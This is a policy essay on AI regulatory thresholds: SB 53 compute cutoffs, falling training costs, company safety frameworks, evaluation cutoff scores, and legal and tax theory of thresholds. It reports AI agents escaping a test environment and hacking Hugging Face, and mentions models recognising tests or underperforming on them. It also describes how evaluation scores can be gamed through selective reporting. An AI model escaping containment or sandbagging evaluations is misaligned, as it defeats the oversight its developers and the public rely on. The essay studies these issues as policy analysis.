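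If the statement holds under California's counting rule, most of the Claude models released in 2026 didn't need a transparency report under SB 53, because that duty applies to each new frontier model. Anthropic's other duties depend on whether it is a frontier developer, and training even one model above 10^26 operations makes it one, however many smaller models it also sells.

Training cost no longer keeps Anthropic's models below 10^26. The company spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). At Jack Clark's 2024 estimate of $104 million, a 10^26 run would have taken about 24% of Anthropic's compute spending for 2023, but would take only about 1% of its spending for the third quarter of 2026. A developer might still keep a model small because smaller models are cheaper to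 run and answer faster.

### How quickly the compute requirement falls

If the compute needed for some ability halves every *h* months, the time it takes to fall by a factor of *F* is

months = *h* × log₂(*F*)

A tenfold fall in the compute an ability needs takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.32 halvings. If the halving time is eight months, that is 8 × 3.32 ≈ 27 months. By about April 2026, a 10^25 FLOP model would therefore have been able to do something that only a 10^26 FLOP model could do in January 2024.

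The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They compared more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated how much less compute the later models needed to predict text equally well. Their 95% interval runs from 5 to 14 months, which also takes in the nine-month estimate behind the earlier calculations. Over a few years, the ends of that interval lead to very different thresholds:

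| Halving time | Time for a tenfold fall | FLOP needed after three years for what once took 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (hypothetical) | 13 months | 2 × 10^23 |
| 5 months | 17 months | 7 × 10^23 |
| 8 months | 27 months | 4 × 10^24 |
| 14 months | 47 months | 1.7 × 10^25 |

A legislature could write a falling threshold into law, with a published schedule that developers could plan around, but the schedule might be far off. In the table, the right threshold after three years differs by a factor of about 25 between halving times of 5 and 14 months, which is more than the gap between the American and European thresholds.

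The estimate also measures how fast the compute needed to predict text falls, and nobody has shown that the compute needed to train a model that can help with a cyberattack or a pathogen falls at the same rate. It could fall faster, for example if a developer distils a large model that already has the skill.

The pace has probably also changed since 2023. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a study of Anthropic's progress by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR concluded that capabilities there were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and thinks AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. This doesn't translate directly into a halving time, because capabilities also improve when a company trains bigger models. But if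 efficiency at Anthropic sped up by the same factor, an eight-month halving time would become four months, and a tenfold fall would take about 13 months. A threshold that a legislature reviews once a year would then be almost ten times too high by the next review.

None of these figures includes what a developer can add after training. Besides the extra inference already mentioned, Ansari points to connecting a finished model to tools and lasting memory, and to compressing abilities that once needed a data centre into models that run on consumer hardware. Halving times for training compute therefore probably understate how quickly dangerous abilities become available below a threshold.

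### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold in SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks Governor Newsom should have accepted the original, broader bill.

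This may have nothing to do with the compute threshold. SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control over a frontier model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the other kinds of reportable incident also involve injury or a link to catastrophic risk. A break-in that physically hurts nobody can therefore fall outside every category, even if the model was trained with 10^28 FLOP. Compute could matter for a smaller model, though. The loss-of-control category covers only frontier models, so a developer whose agent ran on a model trained with 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP wouldn't have to report a loss of control under that category even if somebody died.

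California's report of November 2026 responds to incidents of this kind. When the Governor announced it, he cited dozens of recent cases in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the report after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. It recommends baseline standards for all AI companies and broader incident reporting, which could cover hacks that injure nobody. If the standards do apply to every company, they would also reach models below the 10^26 compute threshold, which would then matter much less. But they would also apply to start-ups that the $500 million revenue threshold was supposed to protect, so the legislature may well restore some threshold.

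### Ways to keep a threshold current

California already has the mildest remedy, a yearly review by the California Department of Technology. The threshold stays fairly predictable for developers, because it changes only when lawmakers pass a new bill. But if lawmakers are slow, the review does little to keep the threshold accurate. If the compute needed to reach a particular ability halves every eight months, each year of delay leaves a threshold meant to track that ability another 2.8 times too high.

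The department's instructions also give it a reason to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow, because it has to recommend a definition of "frontier model" that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Yet in its findings in SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that this may require new legislation. The department could therefore follow its instructions and still recommend a threshold that exempts the models the legislature was worried about. Federal law could instead lead to a lower threshold, because the department has to align with any federal definition that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. If Congress adopts 10^25, for example, California may have to consider lowering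 its number.

Lawmakers can instead let an agency set the number, since an agency can act without waiting for a vote. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the vetoed bill would have let California's Government Operations Agency replace the original compute thresholds by regulation. If the agency adopted no new regulation before January 2027, the old definition would have stayed in force until it did. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would similarly let a new state commission adjust the 10^26 figure.

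An agency that follows the evidence could keep a threshold much closer to the models that matter, but it may also change the threshold halfway through a run that a developer spent a year planning. A long notice period and an exemption for runs already under way would solve most of this problem, though the exemption would also encourage companies to start their runs early. The agency would also become a target for lobbying, which makes delegation less attractive to anyone who values a fixed threshold because it leaves officials little discretion.

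A third possibility is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning tested a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the yearly number above a fixed threshold keeps rising. If the largest run today is about 10^27 FLOP, their rule gives a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the same as California's. Once somebody trains a model with 10^28 FLOP, the relative threshold would rise to 10^27, while California's would remain at 10^26.

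A threshold set relative to the largest training run keeps the regulator's workload stable and spares companies that are far behind the leaders. It suits a law about the frontier but is a poor fit for one about catastrophic harm, since a rival's larger model doesn't make an older one any safer. This problem gets worse as algorithms improve, because the threshold rises while the compute needed for the dangerous ability falls. Developers would also find it hard to plan, because they would need to know the size of their rivals' largest runs, which companies tend to keep secret, and one company's giant run could suddenly release several others from their duties. A regulator could fix the number each January for the year, but it would still need reliable figures from the company with the largest run.

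Capability definitions avoid both kinds of obsolescence, at least in principle. If a law covers any model that can give expert-level help with a biological weapon, it doesn't matter how much compute the training took or how large other models are. Such a law would cover Company B from the earlier example. But developers couldn't be sure before testing whether the law covered their model, a problem Senator Warner's bill would also create, and the test result may depend on how hard the testers try to bring out an ability.

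Many proposals therefore combine the two. Anthropic describes its federal framework as covering models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, but its proposed scope still relies on compute and money. The California ballot measure adds a capability requirement to its tests of company size, and a seven-member commission would define the capability threshold, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. If a law applies only to models that meet both a compute threshold and a capability test, it can exempt a large but harmless model, but it can't cover a small and dangerous one. To cover the small model, the law would have to apply to any model that meets the capability test, regardless of compute.

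The last remedy limits how companies use their chips instead of classifying models. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies shift compute from "capabilities" research, which makes models more able, to uses such as serving customers and safety research. Each company would log and classify its computing jobs and publish the share of compute that went to each purpose, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check the figures. In their example, a company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research would cut this to about 20%.

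In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar delay. Lowering the research share from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3. Epoch says Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. If a company's total compute grows that fast, its research compute returns to the old level after about 12 or 13 months. So a percentage cap never needs adjusting for growth, but it also doesn't limit the absolute amount of research for long.

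A cap is fairly predictable for companies in one respect, because each controls its own share and doesn't need to know what its rivals are doing. How their work will be classified is less certain. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of total compute, a company that reports 15% could really be using 21%. The cap also doesn't identify dangerous models, so a state that wants safeguards on particular models would need another rule. In one version of the proposal, the cap applies only to frontier companies, so someone would have to decide which companies those are, quite possibly with another threshold.

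In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider it very possible that California will introduce and pass a law to slow AI development early in 2027. Their example is a limit on the percentage of compute used for research and development. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature from January on the November recommendations, which include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, where an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Lawmakers would still have to choose a quantity to cap.

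## Company documents on test scores that trigger safeguards

A rule based on what a model can do needs a test and a cutoff score. SB 53 leaves both to developers, who publish them in safety frameworks. When models reached the cutoffs in 2025 and 2026, companies rarely decided what to do next based on the score alone.

### From a threat to a safeguard

One example is how Anthropic handled biological weapons under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) in force when it released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company began with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm and how, which covered someone with roughly an undergraduate science degree who wants to make and release a pathogen. From this it defined a capability level, the ability to "significantly help" such people make and use the weapon. Its staff and contractors then designed tests of that ability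 and set a cutoff score for most of them. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below the capability level, it had to apply safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which include filters against misuse and better protection against theft of the model's weights (its trained parameters).

Almost all the numbers in this chain are cutoff scores. Nobody defined "significantly" with a number or used a formula to combine the results of the different tests. The security standard calls for the company to be "highly protected" against most attackers, and deciding whether it is also takes judgement, although Anthropic guessed that meeting the standard would take 5–10% of its employees.

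Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on July 8, now uses numbers to define capability levels instead of test thresholds. A model reaches the level for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also reaches that level if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to keep accelerating. If models normally improve as much in a year as they would from a ninefold increase in compute, doubling the speed means improving as much as they would from an 81-fold increase. The policy includes no test score that would show either condition has been met, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide.

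OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. OpenAI defines these levels mostly in words. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI decides which risks to track by asking whether they are plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. All five questions call for judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that OpenAI generally doesn't specify how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

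Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels". The company runs early-warning tests and then makes what it calls a holistic assessment, which includes an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels, which bring proportionate safeguards for significant risks below a critical level (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). Safeguards now increase in smaller steps, so a developer has less to gain from scoring just below the critical level.

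### Where three of the numbers came from

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test a model for dangerous abilities every time its effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute measures improvements in algorithms as well as the amount of computation. If a new training method improves a model as much as four times the FLOP would have, its effective compute has grown fourfold. Anthropic wanted to limit how far a model could overshoot a danger level between tests. It also aimed to design the tests to trigger early, while effective compute would still have to grow sixfold before the model became dangerous.

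Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the alarm should go off at 100. If a model is tested at 99 units and doesn't set off the alarm, a fourfold interval means the next test comes at 396, well short of 600. With an eightfold interval, the next test would come at 792, which is too late. This explains why the interval had to be shorter than the buffer, but not why the buffer was sixfold.

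In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence, according to its log of policy updates (2026). It had also finished its latest round of tests three days late. It dropped the buffer and extended the three-month interval to six months, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed testing. It kept the fourfold figure as part of its definition of a "notably more capable" model, which needed full testing, but the current version of the policy no longer includes the figure. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

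Anthropic first used the 50% pass rate as a threshold in tests for early signs that a model could survive and copy itself without human help. Each of the 2023 tasks, such as writing a program that spreads across a small network, was meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task by succeeding once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that someone could easily improve a 10% success rate. Passing half of the tasks triggered ASL-3. The company called 50% a conservative choice that helped create the safety buffer. *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, objected that it was hard to tell how the cutoff related to risk to society.

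In October 2024 Anthropic decided that this level of ability didn't call for ASL-3 after all, and made it a checkpoint that only prompts further testing and preparation. Anthropic used the 50% cutoff again when it tested Claude Opus 4 on 42 real software problems that should each take an engineer more than an hour. Anthropic's current policy doesn't specify a pass rate.

The uplift ratio comes from a trial that Anthropic describes in the Claude Opus 4 system card, a report on the model's tests published alongside the model. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. The first group averaged 25% and the second 63%, an uplift of 2.53×.

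Anthropic's threat analysis had indicated that an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep risk acceptable and 5× or more would add significant risk. The card doesn't include the calculation behind either figure. Anthropic acknowledges in the card that planning on paper is a much weaker proxy than a real attempt, so applying similar cutoffs to paper plans is cautious.

No model could have reached the upper cutoff in this trial, because a perfect score is only four times the control group's 25%. Whether a model reaches the lower cutoff depends heavily on the control group's score. If that group had averaged 22%, the same 63% would have been an uplift of 2.86×, above the cutoff. The reported spread is 13 percentage points. If that is the standard deviation between participants, the average of nine people will often be off by three points by chance. The current policy has no uplift ratio and keeps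 only the words "significantly help".

### How a score depends on luck and on the tester

Suppose a policy requires safeguards for any model that passes at least half of 40 tasks, and that a certain model would pass 55% of all tasks of this kind. It should trigger the safeguards, and on average it will pass 22 of the 40. But if the tasks are independent, the probability of exactly *k* passes is

P(*k*) = C(40, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(40 − *k*)

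where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks out of 40. Adding this up from 0 to 19 gives 21%. The model therefore has about a one-in-five chance of scoring below the line by luck. If the policy asks for more than half, as the software test for Claude Opus 4 did, 20 passes are also too few and the chance rises to 32%.

The test can also trigger safeguards that a model shouldn't need. A model that would pass only 45% of all such tasks has a 32% chance of reaching the threshold by passing at least 20 of the 40.

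A developer could also exploit the noise by giving the 55% model three separate sets of 40 tasks and reporting only the lowest score, which would have a 51% chance of falling below half. This would be a reporting response, since the model stays the same.

Using more tasks reduces the problem, and with 400 of them the chance that a model avoids triggering safeguards by luck falls to about 2%. Repeating the same tasks helps less. Anthropic averaged Claude Opus 4's results on the 42 software problems over ten runs. Averaging removes much of the random variation between runs, but 42 problems are still a small sample of the work the checkpoint covers.

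The number of attempts matters even more when one success is enough. Under the 2023 rule, a model with a 6.7% chance of success on each attempt has a 50% chance of passing a task within ten tries, so on average it would reach the 50% cutoff. If the testers averaged its attempts instead, it would score 6.7%. Leaving aside the difference in the tasks, the 50% cutoff used in 2023 was therefore far stricter on developers than the 50% cutoff applied to Claude Opus 4.

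Anthropic's 2025 system card uses the average result for some tests and the best result for others. On a set of questions about creative biology, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but its best answer out of 30 attempts averaged 0.81. Anthropic considered the average more faithful because an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right, which is reasonable when answers are hard to check. In cybersecurity, an attacker can often see whether a break-in worked, and there Anthropic counted one success in 30 trials as a pass. On a task about speeding up the training of a small model, Claude's best run beat the cutoff of a fourfold speedup, but its average was 2.99, and Anthropic used the average.

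Scores also depend on elicitation, which is how testers draw out a model's ability through better prompts, extra training or useful tools. Anthropic's 2024 review found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355 on a set of AI research tasks with a cutoff of 0.6, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440. Anthropic suggested that this might be partly because it had mainly optimised the prompts for the older model. In early 2026, an experimental scaffold (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) helped Claude Opus 4.6 speed up a program 427-fold, according to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*. The cutoff for that task was 100-fold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared twelve companies' policies and found that only seven covered elicitation.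 Models may also recognise that they are being tested, or perform worse than they could.

Finally, whether a model reaches a cutoff depends on which tasks the testers choose. One biology test for Claude Opus 4 had four parts, and the model had to match human experts on all of them to reach the cutoff. It matched them on protocols, DNA sequences and cloning, but fell well short on interpreting figures. If the testers had left out that part, the model would have reached the cutoff.

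### What happened when scores reached a cutoff

Claude Opus 4 met several of its cutoffs and came close to others. Anthropic's responses varied.

| Test of Claude Opus 4 | Cutoff | Result | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon planning trial | 2.8× acceptable; 5× significant risk | 2.53× | Too close to rule out ASL-3 |
| Long virology task | Under 50% rules out ASL-3; over 80% rules it in | 83%, best of five | More concern |
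| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the average expert score | Above | Test saturated |
| Bioweapon knowledge questions | Match experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | Below, but grading unreliable |
| Software problems | More than half of 42 | 16.6 on average | Below |
| Removing near-duplicate data | Success in 20% of trials | 33% | Test saturated |
| Staff survey | Half say it could replace a junior researcher, or median productivity boost of 3× | 0 of 4 say it could | Below |

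On biology, the company applied ASL-3 as a precaution, without concluding that the model had reached the capability level. One contributor to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, was confused about the difference between a model reaching the level and being treated as if it had. The safeguards are the same, but to apply them as a precaution, the company only has to find that it can't make a convincing case for safety. This is a good way to handle noisy tests, since one lucky score just below the threshold isn't enough to avoid the safeguards.

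The decision still depends on whether the tests measure actual risk. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined this question soon afterwards. Anthropic itself was unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift.

Anthropic called a test saturated when recent models scored so high that the test could no longer rule anything out. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on the virology questions, so another high score revealed little. The data task is harder to judge. Its cutoff was meant to rule out the ability to do software work that takes two to eight hours. Once Claude Opus 4 exceeded the cutoff, Anthropic declared the test "no longer valid" for that purpose and relied on other tests that the model hadn't passed. This may have been right, because one short task is weak evidence of a broad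 ability. But if a company can retire a test whenever a model passes it, exceeding the cutoff has no consequence.

By February 2026, Anthropic had found that most of its automated tests of AI research "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out the next level of autonomy, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted in the newsletter *The Memo* (2026). The company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Their estimates of how much the model increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that such assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

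A survey addresses the ability in question more directly than a coding test does, and the respondents know the work. But surveys are also noisy. If 30% of Anthropic's researchers had thought Claude Opus 4 could replace a junior colleague, there would still have been a 24% chance that four chosen at random all disagreed. Employees also have an interest in their company releasing its models.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 but thought the system for making the decision had broken down. He added that every other company's was worse. A LessWrong post of the same title argues that if a model aces every test for some property, the developer should either presume the model has it or admit that better tests were needed. This seems right as a default. Anthropic could answer that it did admit this, but it did so only after the scores came in, when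 the survey was the only replacement available in time.

The dispute had limited practical consequences. Under the policy at the time, reaching the research level required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The company published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 anyway. The choice between a test and a survey would have mattered much more if the level had required something disruptive, such as a pause.

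A version of Claude Mythos 5.1 that doesn't refuse requests scored in the range for the second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) compares it with the company's own researchers and concludes that it hasn't reached the research threshold.

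OpenAI reached a more cautious conclusion in August 2026, while it was still developing its model Astra. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It based this on tests from the preceding days and expert assessments, so judgement again supplemented the scores, this time in favour of more safeguards.

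### Rewriting the commitment

A company can also change the safeguards that a score triggers. On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which covers theft of a model's weights by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees. The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

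Anthropic argued that its biological threat model involves many people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to result from someone bypassing the filters than from someone stealing the weights. It added that few employees could steal the weights, so excluding them hardly changes the risk. The first argument is plausible, but the second is weaker because one employee could steal and publish the weights, and a company can't patch a stolen copy.

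Whatever the change's merits, its timing made it look as if Anthropic had loosened the standard to fit the release. Anthropic's explanation didn't address whether it could have met the old standard by the release date, which outsiders would need to know to judge the change. The company had already retreated from another commitment in March 2025, when it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time its models reached the level below. It argued that the promise added needless complexity because capability thresholds don't come in neat groups.

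The revision of February 24, 2026 went much further. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised in earlier versions to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it makes no unconditional promise to follow those recommendations. Anthropic cites a collective action problem: if it paused while others went ahead with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe.

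Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. Anthropic's argument has some force, since a pause by one company might achieve little. But competition was not new in 2026, and the company concedes that the situation it fears hasn't arisen yet. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had warned against measuring a model's risk relative to other companies' models, because this could cause a race to the bottom. Under the new policy, Anthropic can make such comparisons when deciding whether to go ahead, but it must also report the absolute level of risk.

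Anthropic still promises that if it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to match its competitors' safeguards if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. "Highly capable" here means past the automated research threshold, so when these promises apply depends on how that threshold is defined.

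Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. Suppose human researchers start to run out of ideas, which halves the speed of AI progress, and AI tools then double it. Progress would be back at its old speed, but twice as fast as it would be without AI. The July version makes clear that this would not reach the threshold, because Anthropic wants to identify the start of a rapid acceleration. The company admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

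OpenAI removed persuasion as a category when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, so no persuasion score, however high, can trigger safeguards under the revised version. The older version had treated persuasion as Critical if a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and left it to other safety measures. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

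The framework that SB 53 makes binding can be a separate document from a company's voluntary policy. Anthropic deals with the law's definitions in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for its legal obligations, and says that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. If a promise appears only in the voluntary policy, California probably cannot enforce it as part of the legal framework.

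## Theory of where to put a threshold and who will stay below it

Lawyers and economists studied cutoffs, mostly in criminal law and taxation, long before anyone set one for AI. Their methods give a specific number if the lawmaker knows the losses on each side of the cutoff, and they predict who will end up just below it.

### When a number is worth the trouble of choosing

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compares the costs of the two kinds of law. A rule usually costs more to create, because someone has to work out its content in advance. A standard usually costs more to use, because people have to guess what it requires before they act and a court has to decide afterwards. The case for a rule therefore gets stronger the more often the law applies.

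Suppose the research behind a good compute threshold costs $20 million, while drafting a standard like "take reasonable care with dangerous models" costs $2 million. Suppose also that checking a model against the threshold costs $10,000, while judging it under the standard costs $1 million in legal and expert time. The threshold costs $18 million more to create but saves $990,000 per model, so it pays for itself after about 18 models.

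This assumes that the number doesn't go out of date. If better algorithms forced the state to redo the research every year, ten covered models a year wouldn't justify the expense, though twenty would. Lawmakers have so far copied 10^26 instead of doing the research, which costs very little. But Kaplow's other argument for rules is that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires, and this is only an advantage if the law requires the right thing.

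Kaplow also distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. A rule could, for example, set different thresholds for biological and general models and change them every January. People who criticize rules as crude are often objecting to simple rules.

### Whether the law should jump at all

In *Line Drawing in the Dark*, the law professor Kolber (2021) imagines a hundred women lined up by height. You have to mark where "tall" begins without knowing whether it means tall enough to reach a shelf or to play professional basketball. Kolber thinks American jurors face this problem when they decide whether a defendant was reckless enough for murder rather than manslaughter, usually without knowing how the sentences differ.

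He recommends, in part, considering a cutoff's consequences when choosing it. He criticises judges and lawyers for borrowing cutoffs from other jurisdictions without asking whether crossing them had the same consequences there. The same criticism could be made of California, which borrowed the 10^26 threshold, and of Anthropic's draft federal bill, which reuses California's harm figures.

The other part is to "smooth" the law, so that a gradual change in the input leads to a gradual change in the output. In a "bumpy" law, a small change in the input sometimes makes a huge difference and sometimes makes none. If a legislature puts a line slightly in the wrong place, a smooth law gives slightly wrong results, while a bumpy one can keep someone in prison for decades too long.

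A smooth AI law might require 100 hours of outside testing for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, and 100 more hours for each doubling of compute. Company A, at 1.1 × 10^26, would owe 446 hours and Company B, at 0.9 × 10^26, would owe 417. That suits two equally dangerous models much better than a single threshold does. The smooth law is still a rule. *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber, 2016) distinguishes the choice between smooth and bumpy laws from the choice between rules and standards. A law that takes away a company's licence for unreasonable conduct, for example, would be a bumpy standard.

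Economists mostly share Kolber's preference in principle. In *Buenas notches*, Slemrod (2013) concludes that notches in a tax system leave people worse off than smoother taxes would, unless notches are cheaper to administer or easier to notice. He gives the example of the American tax on cars with poor fuel economy. At certain points on the scale, a drop of a tenth of a mile per gallon raises the tax by about $800 on average. Slemrod and a co-author calculated that the tax rewarded improvements near these points at a rate of $4,720 per mile per gallon, when the environmental benefit justified about $800. Manufacturers made expensive small changes to cars close to a jump and had little reason to improve the others.

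The usual objection to smooth rules is that they take more work to apply. Slemrod gives the example of a professor who marks from 0 to 100, which gives every student a reason to argue for another point. With letter grades, only students near a boundary have a reason to argue, though they argue harder. Similarly, a regulator with a single line at 10^26 needs precise figures only from developers close to it, while under the testing schedule every developer's exact total would matter. Some duties also don't come in degrees, since a company either has an anonymous channel for whistleblowers or doesn't.

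This reply is weaker than it used to be. Since 2004, Germany has had income tax rates that rise continuously over certain income ranges, and Slemrod reports speculation that electronic filing makes this manageable. Fox and Goldin (2020), in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law*, argue that sliding scales are frequently feasible and often serve the goals of tax law better than sharp lines. For AI, smoothing seems practical for fees and hours of testing, but much less so for deciding whether a company may release a model.

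### Where a tax threshold should go

The best-developed theory of where to put a threshold concerns value-added tax, which a business pays on its sales minus what it buys from other businesses. Most countries exempt firms whose annual sales are below some threshold. *The optimal threshold for a value-added tax* (Keen and Mintz, 2004) derives a simple rule for setting this threshold when the size of each firm is fixed.

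Let *z* be a firm's turnover, *v* the share of turnover that is value added, and τ the tax rate, so the firm would owe τ*vz* a year. Taxing it costs the government *A* in administration and the firm *C* in paperwork. A dollar of public revenue is worth δ dollars in private hands, where δ is more than 1 because raising the same dollar through some other tax would do economic damage.

If the government taxes the firm, it gains τ*vz* − *A*, which is worth δ(τ*vz* − *A*) to society. The firm loses τ*vz* + *C*. The net benefit is

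δ(τ*vz* − *A*) − (τ*vz* + *C*) = (δ − 1)τ*vz* − δ*A* − *C*

This grows with turnover, so the government should tax every firm for which it is positive. It reaches zero at

*z* = (δ*A* + *C*) / ((δ − 1)τ*v*)

With δ = 1.2, *A* = $100, *C* = $500, τ = 0.15 and *v* = 0.4, the threshold is 620 ÷ 0.012, or about $51,700. A firm of that size owes $3,100. Most of this is a transfer from the firm to the government. Society gains only a fifth of it, $620, which covers the two costs.

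The calculated threshold is sensitive to δ, the hardest of the five inputs to measure. It rises to about $101,700 at δ = 1.1 and falls to about $21,700 at δ = 1.5. Brashares, Knittel and colleagues (2014), in *Calculating the Optimal Small Business Exemption Threshold for a U.S. Vat*, arrived at $200,000 for a 10% tax in the United States. Tax authorities don't always base their thresholds on such a calculation. Creedy (2016), in *The Optimal Threshold for GST on Imported Goods*, found that hardly anyone had examined in detail what New Zealand's $60,000 threshold should be.

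The same logic applies to regulation. *Does Size Matter?*, an economic analysis of small-business exemptions, finds that they are efficient when part of the compliance cost is fixed and the benefit of regulating a firm grows with its size. Lighter duties for smaller firms can be efficient for the same reason, and California took roughly this approach with Company C.

### What avoidance does to the answer

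Firms can cut their sales to avoid the tax. Suppose a firm keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar of sales, can't pass the tax on to its customers, and would sell $77,000 a year without the tax. Above the threshold it would owe $4,620 in tax and spend $500 on paperwork, $5,120 in all. Cutting its sales to $51,700 would cost it only $5,060, so it does. Every firm that would otherwise sell between $51,700 and about $77,400 does the same.

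If the government raises the threshold a little, all the firms crowded at the line can produce more, but some firms near $77,400 will join them and stop paying about $4,600 each. If firms are spread evenly across sizes, the lost revenue matters more in this example, and the best threshold is below $51,700. If the number of firms falls steeply enough with size, the extra production matters more, and the best threshold is above $51,700. Avoidance can therefore raise or lower the best threshold, and a lawmaker needs to know how many firms there are of each size to tell which.

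The lawmaker can also keep the threshold where it is and change how much a firm's burden rises when it crosses. In Wei and Wen (2023), small firms pay a simple tax on turnover and larger ones pay the regular tax on profit. A low turnover tax keeps small firms from moving into the informal economy, but it also gives larger ones a reason to cut their sales to qualify for it.

When a rule is meant to prevent harm rather than raise money, exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of the harm, both because nobody regulates them and because the exemption draws harmful activity to them (Kaplow 2019, *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*). A compute threshold could similarly push risky work towards developers below it. For example, a customer who wants a model with few safeguards might buy from one of them.

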